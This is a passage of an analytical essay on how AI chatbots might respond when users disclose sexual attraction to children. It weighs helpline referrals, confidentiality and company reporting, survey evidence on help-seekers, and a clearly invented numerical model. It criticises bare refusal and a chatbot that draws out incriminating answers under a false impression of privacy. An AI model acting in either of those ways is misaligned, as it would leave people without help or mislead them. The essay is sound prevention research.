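Some people follow a chatbot's advice to contact a human service. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) summarizes a report in The Guardian about the National Association for People Abused in Childhood, a British charity for adult survivors. The charity's chief executive, Gabrielle Shaw, said that over the previous six to twelve months some callers had told staff that ChatGPT had directed them to the charity. They had been using it for what she called "therapy and exploration". Support groups think the chatbot gives survivors a way to put their experience into words before they speak to a person.

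This is a more hopeful precedent than the reThink chatbot, whose referrals few Pornhub users followed. The survivors had chosen to talk about the subject, and the suggestion to call came out of that conversation. A man who discloses his attraction because he wants help has also chosen to talk about it.

A survivor may fear that nobody will believe her if she calls, while a man attracted to children may fear losing his job or facing the police. The charity also hears only from people who called, and Shaw didn't say how many did. Nobody knows how many users ChatGPT advised to call who never did. The reports show that some people call a helpline after a chatbot suggests it, but not how often this happens.

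### Who can read the conversation

A man may tell a chatbot about his attraction because he believes that nobody will find out. He could be wrong even if the chatbot responds perfectly, so confidentiality should be considered separately from tone. Users disagree about how private these conversations are. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions (2025)*, one participant was comfortable sharing information because the chatbot was not a real person, while another was uncomfortable "knowing its a bot and it can disclose my information".

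OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement mainly about violence, says that automated systems analyze what users write and how they behave. When these systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff look at the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. Staff may dismiss the case, pass it on for closer investigation or close the account, and users can appeal. The company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

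OpenAI's rules on CSAM are stricter. According to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), it reports every upload of CSAM and every request for it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, and immediately bans the account. Under its newer warnings, at least some attempts to find this material lead first to a temporary pause. US federal law requires online companies to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know of it, but not to search for it.

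A report can identify the user. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of proposals for lawmakers and other companies, recommends that reports include account details, email addresses and phone numbers where available, along with the prompt and device identifiers. It also recommends that a person review a case before the company reports it, and that reports about an adult enticing a child include enough of the chat to make the meaning clear. Those safeguards would help a man whose words look worse out of context, but they also mean that a stranger may read much of what he wrote.

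Even if the company makes no report, it may hold a record that a therapist would treat as medical information. Marcantonio and colleagues warn that leaked data about a person's sexual health could do serious damage, that other AI tools might identify people in anonymized data, and that companies outside the medical system could sell what they collect. Someone attracted to children could lose his home or be put in danger if his data leaked.

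### Attraction, offences, threats and CSAM

A therapist's duty to report depends on where the client lives. The table compares the rules in Germany, Canada and India with OpenAI's published practice:

| What the user discloses | Therapists | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction, with no offence | The attraction is not a crime, but a therapist in much of Canada must report if a child is at risk | No stated rule for reporting attraction alone, though automated checks could flag the message for staff to read |
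| A past offence against a child | Germany protects the client's confidence, India requires a report, and in Canada it depends mainly on whether a child is still in danger | No stated rule for an admission alone; staff investigate further when a CSAM case shows signs of continuing abuse |
| A threat to abuse a child | A therapist in much of Canada must report the risk | Tells the police if the risk of harm to others is imminent and credible |
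| CSAM | Past use typically does not require a report in the Canadian programme | Reports uploads and requests to NCMEC and restricts or bans the account |

Attraction alone is therefore the safest thing to disclose, but confidentiality is less certain with a chatbot than with a German therapist. The therapist can explain in advance what will stay confidential, and the law protects that confidentiality. A chatbot user relies on a company policy that can change, and on software and staff to distinguish attraction from a plan to abuse a child.

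The most awkward case is again the man who confesses to using CSAM and wants to stop, because an automated system could mistake his confession for a request. OpenAI wants American states to make it a crime to attempt to produce or solicit CSAM through a prompt, even when the chatbot refuses. Such a law would not change the legal position of a confession of past use, but mistaking a confession for a request would have more serious consequences.

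Threats are the clearest case for breaking confidentiality, since a child may be in danger that day. OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible because a dangerous user may never name a target or a time. That could help protect children, but it also means users can't know exactly which words would lead to a call to the police. For example, "I am afraid of what I might do" could be a plea for help, a warning of immediate danger, or both.

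### Should the chatbot say this first?

A therapist normally explains the limits of confidentiality before a client says anything the therapist would have to report. The case for a similar warning from a chatbot depends on whether it invites the user to say more. If the user discloses his attraction in his first message, a warning comes too late to cover it. If the chatbot then names a confidential service and stops, the user reveals little else.

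A supportive conversation is different because it includes questions about the user's risk of offending. Those questions help protect children, but the answers are also the statements most likely to involve the company's staff or the police. The chatbot should therefore explain who may read the answers before it asks, because otherwise it is getting the user to incriminate himself under a false impression of privacy.

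Ni and Yang suggest something similar, which they compare to informed consent in therapy. When the system detects that a user wants emotional support, it would explain its role and safety limits before any crisis arises. Their sample wording covers which topics the chatbot might have to restrict but not who can see the chat. A fuller version might be: "Automated systems check these conversations. Staff may read one if it is flagged, and the company may contact the authorities if a child seems to be in danger. Some helplines let you talk without giving your name."

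The main objection to a warning is that it will silence people, including a man who is close to abusing a child and might otherwise have said so. Some people will probably say less. But many people referred themselves to the Canadian programme despite its therapists' duty to report, so limits on confidentiality don't put everyone off. Without a warning, a man who later discovers that strangers read his messages is unlikely to trust the next service, and others may hear about it.

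A warning also has to be accurate. A chatbot that promises complete secrecy could mislead a user into a disclosure with serious consequences. Threatening him with the police for having an attraction could frighten him away from help he is free to seek. Companies should write the warning in advance and keep it current with their policies and local law, so that it doesn't depend on the model's guesses.

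Confidentiality is a reason for a company's chatbot to ask few questions and refer the user early to an anonymous service. It is a poor reason for the chatbot to simply refuse, because the user's first message would stay on the company's servers and he wouldn't be told where he could speak more safely.

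## Who makes these disclosures, and what each mistake costs

People who argue against refusal usually picture a lonely man who has never offended and has told no one. If most people who disclose to a chatbot are like him, turning them away may be the worst mistake. But some may be children themselves, and if many have already offended, a chatbot that only comforts them could overlook a child in danger.

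### Men who want help

The most detailed evidence on who wants help comes from the survey by Salter and colleagues. In late 2022 they questioned 4,918 men in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and counted 642 of them (13.1%) as having a sexual interest in children. A man qualified by giving any one of these answers:

- He would have sexual contact with a child of 14 or younger if nobody would find out.
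- The youngest age he typically finds attractive is 15 or under, or the oldest is.
- He has concerns about his sexual feelings towards people under 18 and would like more information and support.

This definition is much broader than pedophilic attraction, since a man attracted to 15-year-olds meets it.

Of the 642 men, 43.8% gave the last answer, and the researchers classed them as wanting help. The table compares them with the interested men who did not want help. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and if the margin of error includes 1, an apparent difference could be due to chance.

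| Characteristic | Odds ratio | Margin of error (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any sexual offence involving someone under 18 | 2.78 | 1.68–4.59 |
| An online offence | 2.72 | 1.64–4.52 |
| Sexual contact in person | 1.68 | 0.91–3.09 |
| Married or living with a partner | 1.75 | 1.01–3.04 |
| Works with children | 1.83 | 1.09–3.06 |
| Support from family, per point on a 7-point scale | 1.33 | 1.12–1.58 |
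| Anxiety and depression, per point | 1.01 | 0.94–1.09 |

The first figure, 2.78, compares odds (the number of men who have offended divided by the number who have not), so it does not mean that men who wanted help were 2.78 times as likely to have offended. Since 41.9% of the whole group admitted an offence, the odds ratio implies that roughly 56% of the men who wanted help had offended, compared with 31% of the men who did not want help. The difference was clear for online offences but not for physical contact.

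These men were also more likely to have a partner, felt better supported by family and friends, and were no more anxious or depressed than the others. Salter and colleagues suggest that the men may want help because they fear what discovery would do to their relationships and reputation. The survey had no question about motives, and guilt could also explain this, because a man who has offended has more to feel guilty about. Either motive would fit the Czech survey by Martinec Nováková and colleagues, in which the urgency of people's concerns was the only clear predictor of having sought help.

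The survey therefore casts doubt on the picture of the isolated man who has done nothing wrong, although about 44% of the men in it who wanted help reported no offence. It measured how much support men had, not whether anyone knew about the attraction, so a man with plenty of support may still have told no one. The *Impact Report* (2026) from the American branch of the Stop It Now! helpline describes a married father who was terrified by occasional sexual thoughts about his teenage daughter. He had never told anyone about them, or about the sexual abuse he had suffered himself.

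### Reasons for caution about the survey

The 43.8% is hard to interpret because Salter and colleagues counted any man who asked for support as interested, so every man in the survey who wanted help was in the group by definition. A 40-year-old who wanted help because he worried about finding 17-year-olds attractive would be included. We therefore can't infer much from the percentage about how many men with pedophilic attraction want help. This definition probably doesn't explain the link with offending, though. Men who qualified only by asking for support had presumably offended less than the rest, so including them would make the link look weaker.

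The survey's definition of an offence was also broad, because it included any sexual contact between an adult and someone under 18. Whitten, Salter and Woodlock (2026) acknowledge in *The Prevalence and Correlates of Child Sexual Offending Behaviours and Attitudes* that a 19-year-old with a 17-year-old partner would count. Of the 223 men who reported having sexual contact, as adults, with someone under 18, 28% gave no other sign of offending or of interest in children.

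All the participants were paid members of online survey panels. The first company the researchers approached refused to run the survey because it considered the subject "immoral". The second could not say how many men had seen the invitation, so nobody knows how many declined to take part. The researchers did weight the results to match each country's census, and the share of men who admitted online offences (6.0%) was close to the average in earlier studies (5.2%).

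Careless answers are a bigger worry. Of the 6,577 people who finished the survey, 1,506 failed a question checking whether they were paying attention. Whitten and colleagues removed them, along with anyone who admitted answering dishonestly, but one such question will not catch every careless respondent.

Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, showed how much careless answers can distort survey results. Several of them work for CloudResearch, the company that recruited the men for Salter's survey. They repeated an American government survey in which 4% of people said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to avoid COVID-19, and at first they got the same figure. In one of their samples, 5.8% of people claimed to have had a fatal heart attack. After several checks for inattention and false answers, no credible case of drinking or gargling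 bleach remained.

Careless respondents can also make unrelated behaviours look linked, because many of them answer yes to everything. Even random clicking can do this when almost everyone's true answer is no, since nearly every mistake is then a false yes. *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* makes a similar point about questionnaires on psychiatric symptoms. Among the careless respondents in Litman's first sample, dangerous cleaning habits accounted for 27% of the variation in health symptoms, compared with 3.5% among everyone else.

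A few careless answers could have inflated Salter's result. Suppose that 50 men, about 1% of the sample, passed the attention check but carelessly answered yes to every question. They would all count as interested, as offenders and as wanting help. By a rough calculation, removing them would lower the odds ratio from 2.78 to about 1.9. Careless answers could also distort the result on social support, because it depends on how strongly men agreed with a series of statements.

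However, men who answered yes to everything would also have reported more childhood adversity. The men who wanted help did not differ significantly from the others on any of the ten kinds measured, so careless answers are unlikely to explain the whole link. The size of the difference is uncertain, but many men who want help have probably offended already, and helpline records support that conclusion.

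### Helpline callers who have already offended

In Britain, most people who call Stop It Now about themselves do so after an offence. According to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2024/25* (2025), 52% of the helpline's callers were adults worried about their own thoughts or behaviour, and only 18% of these had not yet harmed a child.

The Dutch helpline has reached people earlier than the UK one. Stop it Now! UK and Ireland's *A public health approach to tackling child sexual abuse* (2024) summarizes an evaluation that used data from 2012 and 2013. Among people worried about themselves, 52% of those who contacted the Dutch service had not acted on their feelings, compared with 18% in the UK. The evaluators suggest two reasons. The Dutch service advertised on television, while about a third of British users had heard of the helpline from the police, presumably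 often after an arrest. Dutch therapists are also not allowed to disclose a client's past offences, although they must share concerns about specific future abuse.

In the United States, Stop It Now! reports that 60% of contacts between 2023 and 2025 came before any harm had occurred. That figure can't be compared with the others because it seems to include people worried about someone else.

These differences suggest that how people reach a service affects what share of them have offended. Police officers don't refer people to ChatGPT, so offenders could make up a smaller share of people who disclose to a chatbot than of British callers. The share could still be higher than among men with the attraction in general, if an offence prompts many of them to look for help.

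A user's disclosure of attraction to children may give little indication of whether he has offended. *Characteristics of offending and non-offending CSA helpline users explored* (2020) compared 330 users of the Dutch helpline and found that attraction to minors did not distinguish those who had offended from those who had not. Attraction and offending are strongly linked in the general population, but everyone in this study had already contacted a service about child sexual abuse. A chatbot can't infer whether a user has offended from his attraction or his wish for help.

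A chatbot also shouldn't assume that someone who discloses this attraction is single, middle-aged or friendless. In a survey reported in the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *More people sought our help in 2025*, half of respondents pictured people who view sexual images of children, or have sexual conversations with them online, as loners. The charity says that many people who contact it are young or have jobs, partners or families. One man, who was married with two children when he was arrested, said he had put off getting help partly because he did not recognize himself in the stereotype.

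### When the user is a teenager

Some people who disclose this attraction are under 18. Stop It Now! runs WhatsOK, a separate American helpline for teenagers and young adults. One of the most common questions it received in 2025 was "I feel sexually attracted to a younger child, am I a bad person?" Another young person asked whether having had a sexual thought about someone a few years younger made them a pedophile.

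Teenagers who disclose attraction to younger children often don't qualify for a diagnosis of pedophilic disorder. A 14-year-old attracted to a 12-year-old, for example, is both too young and too close in age to the other child. But a chatbot can't dismiss the risk, because young people commit a large part of child sexual abuse. Smith puts their share at about a third. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation cites police figures showing that they committed 52% of the offences reported in 2023, up from about a third in earlier years.

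Teenagers are also less likely to have told anyone. The British charity runs Shore, a website with a live chat for teenagers who are worried about their own or a friend's sexual thoughts or behaviour. Of the young people it supported, 72% had never talked to anyone about their concerns. This supports the claim that a disclosure can be a rare chance to offer help, at least for this age group.

Services aimed at young people seem to attract many more of them. According to Stop It Now!'s *Helpline Reports*, the main American helpline had 43 contacts from people under 18 in 2021, then a record. WhatsOK, a service aimed at young people, reached 2,387 people between 2023 and 2025, although some were young adults.

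A teenager may not mention their age to a chatbot. A company that closes the account may be cutting off a frightened 14-year-old, and a chatbot that gives only an adult helpline may be sending them to the wrong place. Naming a youth service as well takes one more sentence. The reply should also avoid judging whether the attraction is lifelong or a cause for concern. A 14-year-old who is told it is lifelong may believe it, and one who is told there is nothing to worry about may not mention the younger child they look after.

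### What nobody knows about chatbot users

No published survey appears to show who discloses this attraction to chatbots. Salter and colleagues asked about 13 online activities, but not chatbot use, and collected their data just as ChatGPT was becoming available. Helpline callers are an imperfect substitute because they have already decided to contact a specialist, while a chatbot user may have opened the program to write an email and typed the disclosure on impulse.

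A company must therefore choose a reply without knowing how many of these users have offended, how many are teenagers, or how many want approval rather than help. It can still work out which of these numbers matter most.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Every input in this example is invented. Suppose that 1,000 people tell a chatbot they are attracted to children and ask for nothing harmful. The last column shows how many more or fewer of them go on to offend than if they had never written to the chatbot. A point is a percentage point, so a cut of 2 points would lower someone's chance of offending from, say, 10% to 8%.

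| Reply | Invented inputs | Change in the number who offend |
|---|---|---|
| Decline and refer | 5% (50 people) reach a service, which cuts their chance of offending by 2 points | 50 × 0.02 = 1 fewer |
| Bare refusal | 20% (200 people) feel rejected, which raises their chance by 0.5 points | 200 × 0.005 = 1 more |
| Supportive conversation | 5% reach a service, with the same benefit, but the conversation emboldens 10% (100 people), which raises their chance by 1 point | 1 fewer + (100 × 0.01 = 1 more) = no net change |

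With these inputs, declining and referring ranks first, the supportive conversation second and the bare refusal last. The numbers are invented, and others would produce a different order, so this ranking is not evidence for declining and referring. The supportive conversation scores zero because it prevents one person from offending but leads another to offend who otherwise would not have, which means a different child is seriously harmed.

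The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|
| People who reach a service after either reply that refers them | 5% | At 0%, the supportive conversation ties with refusal, but declining and referring stays first |
| Effect of the service | Cuts the chance by 2 points | If it raises the chance by more than 2 points, refusal comes first |
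| People who feel rejected by a refusal | 20% | At 0%, refusal ties with the supportive conversation |
| Effect of feeling rejected | Raises the chance by 0.5 points | If it cuts the chance by more than 0.5 points, refusal comes first |
| People who feel rejected by a brief referral | 0% | Above 20%, the supportive conversation comes first; above 40%, declining and referring comes last |
| People whom the supportive conversation emboldens | 10% | At 0%, it ties with declining and referring; above 20%, it comes last |
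| Effect of being emboldened | Raises the chance by 1 point | Above 2 points, the supportive conversation comes last |
| People who reach a service after a supportive conversation only | 5% | Above 10%, the supportive conversation comes first |

The choice between a brief referral and a longer conversation depends on whether the longer conversation persuades more people to contact a service, and on how many users it emboldens. How well treatment works matters to this choice only if one approach gets more people into treatment than the other. If the service is ineffective, extra referrals don't help, and any emboldening counts against the longer conversation.

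The fourth row covers the defence of stigma, which is that a cold reply may deter people from offending. If it does, refusing could be the safest choice. But a reply that condemns abuse and names a service might deter them just as well, and refusal would then lose its advantage.

The referral rate greatly affects how many people a reply would prevent from offending, even when it leaves the order unchanged. By Smith's count, only about 0.06% of the warnings on Pornhub led to a request for details of help. At that rate, and with the same invented benefit from the service, declining and referring would prevent one person from offending for roughly every 85,000 disclosures. The rate was far higher at PrevenTell, a Swedish helpline for people at risk of sexually offending against adults or children. According to the International Society for Sexual Medicine's article *Helpline Could Benefit Potential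 Sex Offenders*, more than half of 1,573 callers agreed to give their names, have a further assessment and consider treatment. At 50%, the same reply would prevent 10 people from offending per 1,000 disclosures. The rate for chatbot users is probably somewhere between the rates for people looking for pornography and people who had already called a helpline, but that range is too wide to be much use.

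The example treats all 1,000 people as alike, but they would differ. If the service helped only people who had already offended, and they made up half of those it reached, its benefit would halve. The example also counts only how many people offend, not how many children they harm or how serious their offences are. It leaves out distress and suicide, so a company could have good reason to avoid bare refusals even if those refusals had no effect on offending.

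Nobody has measured any of these inputs for people who disclose to a chatbot. The referral rate would be the easiest to measure. A company could randomly vary the wording of its reply and count how many users open a helpline's page, and the helpline could ask callers whether a chatbot had referred them. Researchers could also ask users how they felt about a reply, though people who left in anger or shame might not answer.

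Measuring the effect on offending would be far harder. Suppose that 5% of users would offend after one reply and 4.9% after another, a difference of one person per 1,000. A randomized trial would need about 740,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the researchers would also have to find out who had offended.
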